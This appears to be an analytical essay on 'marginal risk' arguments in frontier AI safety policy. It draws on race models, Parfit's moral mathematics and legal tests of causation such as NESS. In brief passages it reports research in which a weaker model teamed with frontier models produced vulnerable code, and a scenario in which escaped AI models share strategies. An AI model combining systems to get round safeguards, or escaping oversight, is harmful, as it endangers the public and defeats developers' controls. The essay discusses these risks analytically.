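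The gain depended heavily on the weaker model. Mixtral 8x7B could already write vulnerable code in 25% of cases, and adding Opus raised this only to 31%. The coding and hacking problems were machine-written. Breaking the frontier models' safeguards directly might have worked better on some tasks, but the researchers did not try very hard to do so. These models are long out of date, so the percentages matter less than the mechanism.

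The coding results also show that the same model can seem essential or irrelevant depending on which other models are available. If Opus and Llama had been the only two models, removing Opus would have lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points and removing Llama by 43. These add up to almost twice the actual rate, as in the earlier case of D and E, whose models were dangerous only together. But Llama also succeeded in 39% of cases with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the Claude 3 family. If a competitor had offered a model like Haiku, withdrawing Opus would have lowered the rate by only about 4 points. Attackers may need some frontier model without needing any particular one, in which case each frontier developer's but-for estimate is again close to zero.

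Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a model in combination with others for as long as it is in use, because every new release by any developer creates new combinations. A developer's marginal risk can therefore rise without any change to its own model.

### Accidents and loss of control

An accident can happen without anyone seeking out the most dangerous model. Williams and colleagues give the examples of a model that offers harmful health advice or assists a suicide attempt. If a second developer weakens its safeguards against such accidents, its users face a new risk, however risky the first developer's model already is. The effect of withdrawing a model depends on what its users do next. If seven in ten would move to an equally risky model and the rest would stop using AI, the withdrawal would prevent three in ten of that model's accidents.

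The brief suggests that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing loss of control, two could double that chance. This is nearly right if the two models fail independently, since the combined chance is 1.99%, but not if they share a flaw. The brief also suggests that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies and become harder to control than any one of them. In that case the second model could add more risk than the first, though the brief offers no evidence on how likely this is.

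### A court's view of perfect substitution

An American court examined a similar assumption in a case about coal. The Bureau of Land Management had approved four leases on federal land in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The leases would extend the life of two mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008. Even so, the bureau in effect put the leases' marginal emissions at zero. It concluded that refusing them would not appreciably change national emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

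In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), Judge Briscoe, writing for the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, called this a "long logical leap". The bureau's reasoning required either that losing so much supply would not raise the price of coal, or that a higher price would not shift even a little demand to other sources of energy. The bureau had itself written that coal from the basin was cheaper than its likely replacements. The court found that the bureau's theory, which lawyers call "perfect substitution", contradicted basic economic principles, as E&E News reported in *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*.

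The court ordered the bureau to revise its analysis but left the leases in force. It did not decide how much of the coal other mines would replace, and the environmental groups that sued had given the bureau no figures of their own. Even if other coal replaced 90% of this coal and carbon-free energy replaced the rest, refusing the leases would still prevent about 38 million tons of emissions a year.

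The comparison with AI works better for accidents than for attacks. Millions of users, like buyers of coal, use a product less when it becomes more expensive or less convenient, and some stop using it. A small group planning a biological attack needs only one adequate model, so substitution could be nearly perfect for that group. Developers should estimate the replacement rate in both cases, and any developer that puts it at 100% should be able to explain why.

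### When other developers respond

Suppose attackers would all switch to B if only A withdrew, but there is a 20% chance that B would follow A in withdrawing. If A withdrew, there would then be a 20% chance that the risk of the biological attack is zero and an 80% chance that it is 9 in 1,000, for an average of 7.2 in 1,000. A's withdrawal would therefore reduce the risk by 1.8 in 1,000 on average. A's but-for estimate is still zero because it is defined with B in place, so it no longer matches the expected effect of A's withdrawal.

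Counting the response does not turn the estimates into shares of the total. If A also had a 20% chance of following B, the estimates for A and B, plus C's 3, would sum to 6.6 in 1,000. If both chances were 50%, the sum would happen to equal the total of 12, and if A and B were each certain to follow the other, it would be 21.

Developers' own policies give some reason to expect them to respond to one another. Under the competitor clauses of 2025, a developer that drops its safeguards may cause others to drop theirs. Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could start such a race to the bottom. Stronger safeguards can also spread, and Anthropic presents its commitments to keep up with safer competitors as a way to avoid that race. A developer whose rivals have such policies cannot consistently treat their conduct as fixed.

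It is much less clear how likely a rival would be to follow if one developer withdrew. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of other American AI companies voiced support. These statements concern a pause that everyone joins, so they are weaker evidence of what the others would do if one developer stopped alone.

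*Racing to Ruin* models two firms whose research could trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Stopping is irreversible. If the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other does. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. When each learns this too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, and they always do if each has too little trust that its rival is rational.

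*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which the firms can pause and resume. Of racing and mutual restraint, only racing can last when the risk is low, and only restraint when it is high. In between, either can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a time. The chance that B would follow A could therefore be close to zero or close to one for the same two companies, depending on how dangerous they think the technology is and how well they can observe each other.

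### What one more competitor does to everyone's care

A developer can also affect the others just by competing with them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

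Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Lower safety also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

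With μ and e both equal to 1, three teams each choose a safety level of one third, and the risk of disaster is 67%. If one team disappeared and the other two kept the same safety level, one of them would still win and the risk would still be 67%. Every team's but-for estimate is therefore zero. But the two remaining teams would instead raise their safety level to one half, which would lower the risk to 50%. The third team therefore adds 17 percentage points of risk, entirely by leading the other two to choose a lower safety level.

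Gan (2026) isolates the same effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model where AI companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Gan assumes that the danger at any given speed does not depend on the number of companies, so extra competitors raise the risk only by making everyone race harder.

| Model | Two competitors | Three | Five |
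|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities unknown (μ = 1, e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Gan | 53% | 75% | 81% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, each team knows only its own capability (μ = 5, e = 0.5) | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and fitted the model to it, so the table is useful for showing the direction of the effect, not as a forecast. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

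The last row is an exception, in that adding teams lowers the risk. When teams know only their own capability, just the weaker ones take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Adding teams lowers the risk only if capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 1 and the same enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

Other recent work mostly supports the view that competition reduces care. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and finds that having more firms shifts resources towards speed. With enough firms, each keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off, because a rival's catastrophe would hit it anyway. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*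 (2026), human participants often chose unsafe development even at the highest level of private risk. However, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also make firms wait, because each wants to learn from its rivals' experience before it deploys its own AI.

### Whether a careful developer can lower the total risk

If a developer's presence makes others more careful, its marginal risk can be negative. Anthropic makes a similar argument when it warns that a careful developer that paused alone could leave the world less safe. Suppose A's safety research keeps the risk from B's model at 9 in 1,000. If A stopped, that risk would rise to 12 and the total would rise from 12 to 15, so A's presence would lower the total by 3 in 1,000.

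For this to be true of a real company, its rivals would have to continue at nearly the same speed, with weaker safeguards. The company's work would have to reduce the risk from their models by more than the company adds through its own models and the competitive pressure it creates. That work would also have to require staying at the frontier. Research the company has already published does not count, since others could still use it after a pause.

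The race models give some evidence of how rivals would react. According to the University of Chicago's account, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, competitors in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues should slow down if one company convincingly commits to greater caution. In Gan's model, if one of three companies cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Without their reaction, it would fall to about 61% by Gan's formula. A rule binding all three would reduce the risk to 6%, so restraint by one company helps, but much less than a common rule.

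In Gan's model, when one company slows slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up. With N companies, the rivals speed up if the prize for commercial leadership is worth less than N(N − 2) times what each company has at stake besides the prize. This threshold is 3 times for three companies and 15 times for five, so slowing slightly is more likely to backfire when there are more companies.

None of these calculations tests Anthropic's main argument. In Gan's model, each company spends a fixed share of its computing power on safety, and what one company learns does not protect the others. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* do not share safety research either. A model without such sharing cannot show how much would be lost if a careful company stopped. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project could improve outcomes in some circumstances, partly by encouraging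 private firms to be more careful. But that project would put safety ahead of speed, and a company that has to keep up with its rivals may be unable to.

Direct evidence is scarce because, by Anthropic's own account, the situation it fears has not yet arisen. The history of safety frameworks suggests that developers can copy each other's exceptions as well as their safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first, and OpenAI added a competitor clause six months after Anthropic broadened its own. The order of events does not prove that Anthropic caused either development, but a company that claims credit for spreading good practice should also consider whether it has helped spread the exceptions.

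Outsiders also have reason to be cautious because any developer can claim to be more careful than its competitors, and these claims cannot all be true. Anthropic's rules for marginal risk analysis do not specifically require an estimate of how competitors would respond to a pause, although that response could determine whether the company's marginal risk is positive or negative.

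## Whether adding little risk excuses a developer

Suppose that A's but-for estimate of zero is correct, and that A's withdrawal would not change how any other developer behaves. A could then argue that an act's effects make it wrong only if they leave things worse than they would otherwise have been. Releasing the model makes things no worse, so by this argument the model's danger does not make the release wrong. The release could still be wrong for another reason, such as A having promised not to do it.

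One way to reject the conclusion is to reject the second premise, which is false if the estimate is close to zero but not zero. In the earlier case where one in five attackers would not switch, A adds 0.9 in 1,000, which means 900 expected deaths if the attack would kill a million people. In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) includes among the five ignoring very small chances when the stakes are very high. If nuclear engineers ignored any component with a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, many reactors with many such components would soon run that risk a million times.

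An estimate of marginal risk therefore has to be small when multiplied by the number of possible deaths, not just small compared with the total risk. The fairest test of the first premise is a case where the estimate is exactly zero.

### Two shots, one death

In Parfit's simplest case, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot would have killed him, so he would have died even if one of them had not fired. On the first premise, neither shot's effects make it wrong, even though X and Y together killed the man. Parfit finds this absurd. A and B are in the same position as X and Y as far as effects go.

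Parfit thinks that a person harms someone only if the victim would have been better off had that person acted otherwise. Neither X nor Y meets this condition, so neither individually harmed the man. But Parfit rejects the assumption that only the effects of a single act matter. He proposes that an act that harms no one may still be wrong "because it is one of a set of acts that together harm other ...".

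The principle also covers acts that would take effect at different times. In another case, X gives a man a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y shoots him dead before it takes effect. The bullet shortens the man's life by only a few minutes and spares him pain. But he would have lived if neither had acted, so Parfit concludes that both acted wrongly. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse itself by showing that attackers would have got what they needed from a rival first.

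The comparison with murderers is unfair to developers in one respect, because X and Y want the man dead, while A wants to sell a product. Part of our reaction to the shooters may come from their intentions. Parfit moved towards this view. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), a draft he called very rough, he withdrew the principle about sets of acts and wrote that "the mistake was mine".

The draft separates two senses of "wrong". An act is objectively wrong if the agent ought not to do it given all the facts, and subjectively wrong if he ought not to do it given what he has reason to believe. Parfit now held that X and Y together act wrongly in the objective sense but that neither does individually. If neither knew about the other, each had reason to believe that his own shot would kill, so each acted wrongly in the subjective sense.

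If each knows that the other will fire, this explanation fails, and Parfit asks why they fired. If they had agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to shoot. Without an agreement, they may still deserve blame for a bad motive.

Frontier developers know about one another's models, so Parfit's later view is more lenient towards them than his earlier one. But it draws attention to what they did before the risk was overdetermined. The competitor clauses of 2025, in which a developer announces that it may lower its safeguards if a rival does, are not an agreement, and a developer can publish one without wishing anyone harm. But a rival that is thinking of lowering its own safeguards can then expect the developer to follow. The announcement may therefore make a difference even if the later relaxation does not.

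### The trapped miners

Parfit thinks it is also a mistake, at least as a guide to action, to respond to the zeros by giving each contributor an equal share of the total. With equal shares, A and B would each be responsible for 4.5 in 1,000 of the biological risk. He imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all the miners. You could join them or save some other people on your own.

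| | First mission | Second mission |
|---|---|---|
| Other people who will stand on the platform | Four | Three |
| Your equal share if you join | 20 lives | 25 lives |
| Difference you make by joining | None | 100 lives |
| Lives you could save elsewhere | 10 | 50 |
| What saves the most people | Going elsewhere | Joining |

In both missions, comparing your share of the lives saved with the number you could save elsewhere gives the wrong answer. It would lead you to join the first mission, and ten people would die needlessly. You would leave the second, and the hundred miners would die so that you could save fifty others.

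Developers could make the same mistake. Suppose A can afford either to withdraw its model or to pay for a safety measure that lowers some unrelated risk by 3 in 1,000. If A goes by its equal share of 4.5 in 1,000, it will withdraw, which would prevent nothing as long as B carries on. D and E, whose models are dangerous only together, could make the opposite mistake. D's equal share is also 4.5, so D would choose a safety measure that lowers an unrelated risk by 6 over withdrawing, although withdrawing would remove the whole 9.

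The examples of the shooters and the miners seem to conflict because they concern different questions. The miners example is about deciding what to do, and the right figure for that is the but-for estimate, corrected for how others would respond. That figure is the wrong one for apportioning a shared harm, because it is zero for each shooter even though they share in the death. A can therefore cite its zero to explain why withdrawing alone would achieve nothing, but not as evidence that it has no part in the 9.

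A marginal figure can mislead even as a guide to action when somebody could change what several people do. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, find this error in the way some philanthropists choose charities. These donors assume that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last one did, which the paper calls "myopic marginalism". A farmer could make the same mistake if her field were full of heavy rocks that each took two people to lift. One worker alone would move nothing. If she assumed that a second would do no better, she would never hire anyone, even though two workers together could clear the field.

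A regulator who judged the withdrawals of A and B separately would never begin either one. Côté and Steuwer would compare whole groups instead. They give footbinding as a historical example. A family that gave it up alone would only have damaged its daughter's prospects, but after lasting a thousand years, the practice ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up.

They use the Shapley value to give equal credit to the two people who lift a lump, but warn that nobody in aid work has the information needed to calculate it. The calculation is smaller for three developers because the risk function has only eight values, but each would be an uncertain estimate.

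### Many small contributors and a few large ones

Other philosophers have tried to find a fault in the excuse "it makes no difference" without appealing to sets of acts. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) considers a scientist who defends taking a job improving chemical weapons by saying, correctly, that somebody else would otherwise do the work. Few people would accept this excuse from a hired killer, but Glover finds it very hard to refute if one judges acts mainly by their consequences.

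Some harms come by degrees. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They later develop scruples, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all of them go hungry again. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, we should count each as a hundredth of that harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It does not apply to outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as elections, where an extra vote for a candidate who has already won adds nothing.

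Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that when an outcome has thresholds, an act that will probably change nothing can still have a harmful expected effect. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who does not know how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order of 25. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one more chicken raised and killed. Kagan argues that gradual harms have thresholds too. If a thousand switches take a victim from no pain to agony, the victim's answer to "are you in pain?" must change at some switch.

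The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that expected effects can solve this problem in general. In reply to Kagan, she argued in effect that they cannot explain why an act is wrong when there is no precise fact about whether its outcome is harmful. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post that disputes her view, she also cites Mark Budolfson's point that a customer may know something about the supply chain. If shops and suppliers hold large buffers, a single purchase may be much less likely to change an order than the average suggests. Budolfson develops his case against the expected-effect reply in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden objects that some collective problems have no trigger.

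Vagueness matters little for a biological attack, which either happens or does not. The customer's knowledge matters much more, because Kagan admits that his argument fails if the customer has reliable information that 66 other people will buy chickens that day. A 67th purchase would then certainly change nothing, and someone who cares only about effects would have no objection to it. A frontier developer can be in much the same position, because one dangerous model is enough for the attack and A can see that B's is already on sale.

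However, A's knowledge may be less secure than it looks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that B's model will disappear or become safe this year for reasons unrelated to A. A's presence then adds an average risk of 0.09 in 1,000, or 90 expected deaths in an attack that would kill a million people. Under Kagan's reply, A must therefore still count that chance before reporting that it adds no risk.

Glover's fractions and Kagan's expected effects suit cases with many small contributors, such as drivers or shoppers, who add to a gradual harm or cannot tell how close they are to a threshold. Parfit's set of acts better suits the case of a few large developers, because each one's model may be enough for the attack on its own and each developer can identify the others.

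Glover answers the scientist mainly by appealing to side effects. A refusal on principle may do a little to discredit weapons research among colleagues, and the number of people who do something can affect how many do it next, which Glover calls a spiral. He concedes that side effects will not always settle the matter, since accepting the job might have better consequences for a scientist with no influence, a large family and hardly any chance of other work. Glover contrasts people without influence with Bertrand Russell, whose dissent could matter enormously. A frontier developer is much closer to Russell, so an estimate that it adds no risk is doubtful if it leaves out the influence of the developer's example.

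### Who belongs to the set

Parfit's principle needs a rule for deciding whose acts to consider together. The man would have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For the biological attack in the three-developer example, this group is A and B. C is not part of that group but is solely responsible for the other hazard.

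The rule does not always pick out a single group. Suppose an attack needs any two of three models, and all three are on sale. No single withdrawal would prevent the attack, but any two would, so each of the three possible pairs of developers is a smallest group. Parfit's example of five people standing on a platform that needs only four raises the same difficulty. One could add a rule that counts every developer belonging to at least one smallest group.

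Developers who release later are a harder case. In discussing benefits, Parfit imagines people pouring pints of water into a cart for wounded soldiers. Someone who arrives when the cart is full, and knows it, has no reason to add another pint. A similar rule for harm would imply that a third developer does nothing wrong by releasing an interchangeable model after A and B, which is very close to the argument from marginal risk.

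But a developer decides every day whether to keep its model on sale, and once the newcomer arrives, A and B are just as dispensable as the newcomer. A rule that excuses the newcomer would then excuse all three, even though the risk would still be 9 in 1,000.

Nefsky raises a deeper objection in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. She asks why an act that makes no difference should count as one of the acts that together do the harm, and why membership of the group should make it wrong. She notes that Parfit later admitted that his additional rules exclude the acts he wanted to include. She also considers the philosopher Christopher Kutz's proposal that people take part in a collective act when they intend to contribute to a shared project. Rival AI companies have no shared project of making attacks possible, just as drivers have no shared project of changing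 the climate.

Competitors could still join a project to prevent the harm. But Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that participating in such a project gives a person a reason to act only if the act might help. If participating only means expressing support, a person could hold up a banner instead. Similarly, a developer could sign a statement in favour of restraint and keep selling its model.

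Nefsky's objections count strongly against using the set principle to prove that A alone acts wrongly, but they do not show that A and B together act acceptably. Parfit still held that they act wrongly together after he withdrew the principle, and this judgement matters most to a government that can regulate both.

### When the others will not stop

A's obligations also depend on why B carries on. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post, considers a person surrounded by people who are determined to cause some harm whatever that person does. Trying to cooperate with them would be pointless, and they are at fault. According to the post, the real problem is moral theories whose followers can all comply and still cause a disaster together. A's opening argument has this defect, because if A and B both act on it, each complies perfectly and the risk remains 9 in 1,000.

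So A has a fair excuse if B is reckless and would go ahead anyway. The excuse is much weaker if B goes ahead only because it expects A to, since each is then using the other as its excuse and an agreement between them could end the risk. Statements by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic about a joint pause suggest that at least some developers are in the second situation.

Asking "What if everyone did that?" can also lead to bad decisions. Glover warns that a country that applied this test without regard to how others would react might disarm alone and be destroyed. A duty to stop regardless of what other developers do could be similarly harmful. In his 1988 draft, Parfit argues that someone should try for the better outcome if there is the slightest chance that enough others will do the same, provided that trying does no harm. A developer that withdraws loses revenue and perhaps useful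 safety research, so A has to weigh those losses against the chance that B will stop too.

Trying to persuade others requires less sacrifice from a developer. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that people who have done the best they could, given what others did, may still have failed in their duty. They should have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better, and whether they could have persuaded it to. Anthropic's current policy has a similar requirement. When the company relies on marginal analysis, it must report what it has done to alert the public and push for regulation.

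The set principle gives an odd result for a developer that makes the world safer. Suppose again that A's safety research keeps the risk from B's model at 9 in 1,000, and that the risk would rise to 12 in 1,000 if A stopped. The smallest group whose absence would remove the biological risk is still A and B, so the principle counts A among those who create the risk, even though A lowers it.

Another of Parfit's cases suggests how a developer might be excused. X has poisoned a man, who will die painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by an act that will also kill the man at once and without pain. Y does it because the man is already dying. If X had not poisoned him, Y would not have acted and the man would have lived. X alone is therefore the smallest group that could have prevented the man's death by acting differently, and Parfit thinks that Y does the right thing.

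A could compare itself to Y only if it entered solely because B was already building dangerous models and would stop if B stopped. Nobody can observe what A would do without careless rivals, but A can commit in advance to how it would act. Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close is a limited commitment of this kind.

### The second careless laboratory

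Krueger also objects to marginal risk on moral grounds. If a biology laboratory's poor security created a 1% chance of a pandemic every month, learning that another laboratory was just as careless would not make the staff's conduct acceptable. Krueger allows that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a good excuse, but doubts that most people would accept it from someone who puts everyone's life at risk.

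The example is persuasive, but it does not test the first premise. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, closing either one would still lower the monthly risk by 0.99 percentage points, so an honest but-for estimate is already enough to find both at fault. The example is therefore a good reply to a developer that uses a rival's poor safeguards to excuse its own accidents. It is much less relevant to two models that the same attackers could use interchangeably, which are more like Parfit's shooters.

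Krueger also objects that the concept of marginal risk damages cooperation. In Krueger's view, developers should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, but a policy based on marginal risk makes it normal for each to go ahead because the others do. Glover saw a related danger in accepting the "no difference" excuse at all. Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) explain that people who believed in the excuse would use bad arguments to rationalise terrible behaviour. Glover therefore considers whether only a few people should know about it. But when a developer relies on the excuse in a published safety framework, every competitor can read it and cite it.

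A commenter on LessWrong replied that nobody justifies working on advanced AI by how little risk they add, and that people do it because they believe their own contribution improves the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that the criticism was aimed at institutions' use of marginal risk, not at individuals' reasons for working in the field. The commenter's "nobody" is also too broad if it covers decisions about safeguards, because Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that it might lower its safeguards on the grounds that the increase in risk attributable to the company would be small.

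Still, arguing that its work does more good than harm is a better defence for a developer than arguing that it adds little risk, because the developer then has to show that its work does some good. It also has to count the good in the same way as the harm. If B would supply the attackers in A's absence, B would presumably also supply most of the doctors and programmers who use A's model for useful work, so A would add close to no benefit by serving them. A can claim only the benefits that B would not have provided, such as those from A's own safety research or its influence on regulation, and there is little evidence for those effects.

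## Legal tests of causation when several acts would each suffice

Courts decide cases much like that of Parfit's two shooters. A person who sues over an injury normally has to prove that the defendant's wrongful conduct caused it. The usual test applies the same subtraction as a but-for estimate. If the injury would have happened without the conduct, the conduct was not a cause. Under this test, neither shooter caused the death. Judges have rejected such results for more than a century, and the tests that they and legal scholars use instead give A and B a figure other than zero.

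The American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers, judges and academics, publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements. Its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* keeps the but-for test as its general rule. A harm can have many but-for causes, and a defendant's conduct only has to be one of them. The test therefore works well for D and E, whose models are dangerous only together, and counts each of them as a cause. It has trouble with cases where there are more causes than were needed to produce the harm.

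### Two fires and one house

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul and Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a 1920 Minnesota case, sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin, and the combined fire burned the plaintiff's property. Kohn explains in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* that the other fire could have done all the damage by itself, so the railway's fire was not a but-for cause. The court treated it as a cause anyway. If two careless companies had started the two fires, the but-for test would have cleared both of liability, and the owner would have lost the compensation that would have been due if only one company had been careless.

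The plaintiff in *Anderson* only had to show that the railway's fire was a "material or substantial factor" in the damage. The American Law Institute adopted the phrase "substantial factor" in its first Restatement of tort law, in 1934, but the phrase does not tell a jury how to decide. Stapleton's *Factual Causation* quotes the legal scholar Dan Dobbs calling it "not so much a test as an incantation". The phrase also combined two separate questions, whether the conduct contributed to the harm and whether the defendant should have to pay for it. In 1934, a jury deciding whether a factor was substantial was supposed to consider whether the result looked "highly extraordinary" in hindsight. An extraordinary result may be a reason to excuse the defendant, but it has no bearing on what caused the harm, and the institute deleted this consideration in 1948.

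The Restatement also had a more definite rule for cases like *Anderson*. If two forces were "actively operating" and each was enough to cause the harm by itself, a jury could find that the defendant's negligence was a substantial factor. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright 2001) gives an example that this rule leaves out. Suppose a chain can hold 200 pounds. Bob carelessly lets it rust until it can hold only 150, and Carol, who does not know about the rust, carelessly hangs 220 pounds from it. The chain would have broken under Carol's load even without the rust, and it would have broken at the rusty link even if she had hung only 200 pounds. But rust is not an active force, so the rule covers neither Bob nor Carol.

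The rule also fails when each contribution is too small to do the harm alone. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case, 26 mill owners each discharged sewage into a creek. Each discharge was "merely nominal", but the combined stench made the plaintiff's land downstream useless. No single discharge was necessary or sufficient for the harm, yet the court held that all the mill owners had caused it.

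### The NESS test

In 1959, the legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a test that can deal with the merged fires. Wright extended it in 1985 and argued that it works for every kind of case. Under this test, called the NESS test, an act is a cause if it was a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set of conditions that were actually present. The set would not have been sufficient without the act, but the harm might still have occurred because another sufficient set was present too.

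The philosopher John Mackie had a closely related idea, that a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient (INUS). According to *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001), Mackie's version, unlike Wright's, excludes causes in overdetermined cases.

In the case of the merged fires, the conditions present were the railway's fire, the other fire, dry fuel along the way, oxygen, no heavy rain, and a house still standing. Without the other fire, the remaining conditions are still enough to burn down the house. If the railway's fire is also removed, they are not. The railway's fire was therefore necessary to a sufficient set, which makes it a cause under the NESS test. The same steps, with the fires exchanged, show that the other fire was a cause too. The test excludes irrelevant facts. If the person who lit one of the fires had a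 pink ribbon in her hair, the ribbon could be added to the set, but the set would be sufficient without it, so the ribbon is not a cause.

In an illustration in the Restatement, Able, Baker and Charlie each carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls over the edge and is wrecked. Any two pushes would have been enough to move the car, but one would not, so no single push was necessary or sufficient. However, the set made up of Able's push, Baker's push and the position of the car is enough to send it over the edge, and Baker's push and the car's position alone are not. Able is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so are Baker and Charlie.

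The NESS test also works for an attack that needs any two of three models, a case where Parfit's smallest-group rule does not identify a single group. Each developer belongs to a pair that is sufficient for the attack, and the pair would not be sufficient without that developer, so all three count as causes.

The same reasoning applies to the mill owners, with larger numbers. If fifteen discharges were enough to ruin the land, each owner's discharge was necessary to a set containing it and fourteen others. Wright extends this to contributors of different sizes. If one owner had made fifteen of the discharges and another the remaining eleven, the first owner's discharges alone would have been enough to ruin the land. The second owner's eleven would still count as a cause, because they form a sufficient set with four of the first owner's. Wright expects readers to stop following the argument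 here, and does not think juries should have to apply the test in this form.

Cases of pre-emption need a further step. Suppose the railway's fire reaches the house only after the other fire has burned it down. The railway's fire would have been enough to destroy the house, but any set of conditions sufficient for it to do so must include its arriving before the house has burned down. It arrived too late, so only the other fire was a cause.

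| Case | But-for causes | Enough without the others | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fires merge, and either would have been enough | Neither | Both | Both |
| One of the fires arrives after the house has burned | Neither | The earlier fire | The earlier fire |
| Three people lean on a car, and two would have been enough | None | None | All three |
| An attack needs the models of both D and E | Both | Neither | Both |

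In one of Parfit's cases, a man is poisoned and then shot dead before the poison takes effect. Under the NESS test, only the shooter caused the death, but in *Reasons and Persons* Parfit thought that both the poisoner and the shooter had acted wrongly. The two judgements are compatible, because someone can do a terrible thing that by luck causes nothing. A legal test of causation therefore cannot settle the moral question by itself.

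### What the rules now provide

The institute dealt with the merged fires separately in section 27 of the Restatement (Third). Under that section, if each of several acts alone would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time, each is a factual cause. Article 3:102 of the *Principles of European Tort Law*, a set of model rules drawn up by scholars, is almost the same (Ferey and Dehez, 2016, *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*). The words "at the same time" in both rules exclude a fire that arrives too late. The European article covers the fires but not the car, because no single push would have moved the car. Under the Restatement, which includes the car as an illustration to section 27, all three people are causes.

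The NESS test has been more popular with scholars than with judges. In *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, West found little interest in the test in Britain and no sign that American courts used it expressly. Courts more often keep the but-for test and make exceptions to it.

Wright finds that courts generally excuse a defendant who can prove that the injury would have happened anyway without anyone's wrongdoing, for example because of a fire started by lightning. The defendant remains liable if the other sufficient cause was also wrongful. *Anderson* does not fit this distinction neatly because nobody knew how the other fire had started. When Kohn wrote, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the American Law Institute was debating whether to bar recovery whenever the other cause was innocent. Kohn imagines a woman who catches the virus and dies after lunch with two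 infected colleagues, only one of whom knew that she was infected. The dead woman's estate could sue that colleague under *Anderson*, but the proposed change could let her avoid liability by pointing to the colleague who did not know.

This distinction matters for the competitor clauses of 2025, which a rival's weak safeguards can trigger. If those safeguards are poor enough to be negligent, the rival's model is a wrongful cause, and on Wright's account "it would have happened anyway" then fails as a defence. The defence would be stronger if the rival had taken every reasonable precaution and its model had still been enough for the attack.

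### Objections to NESS

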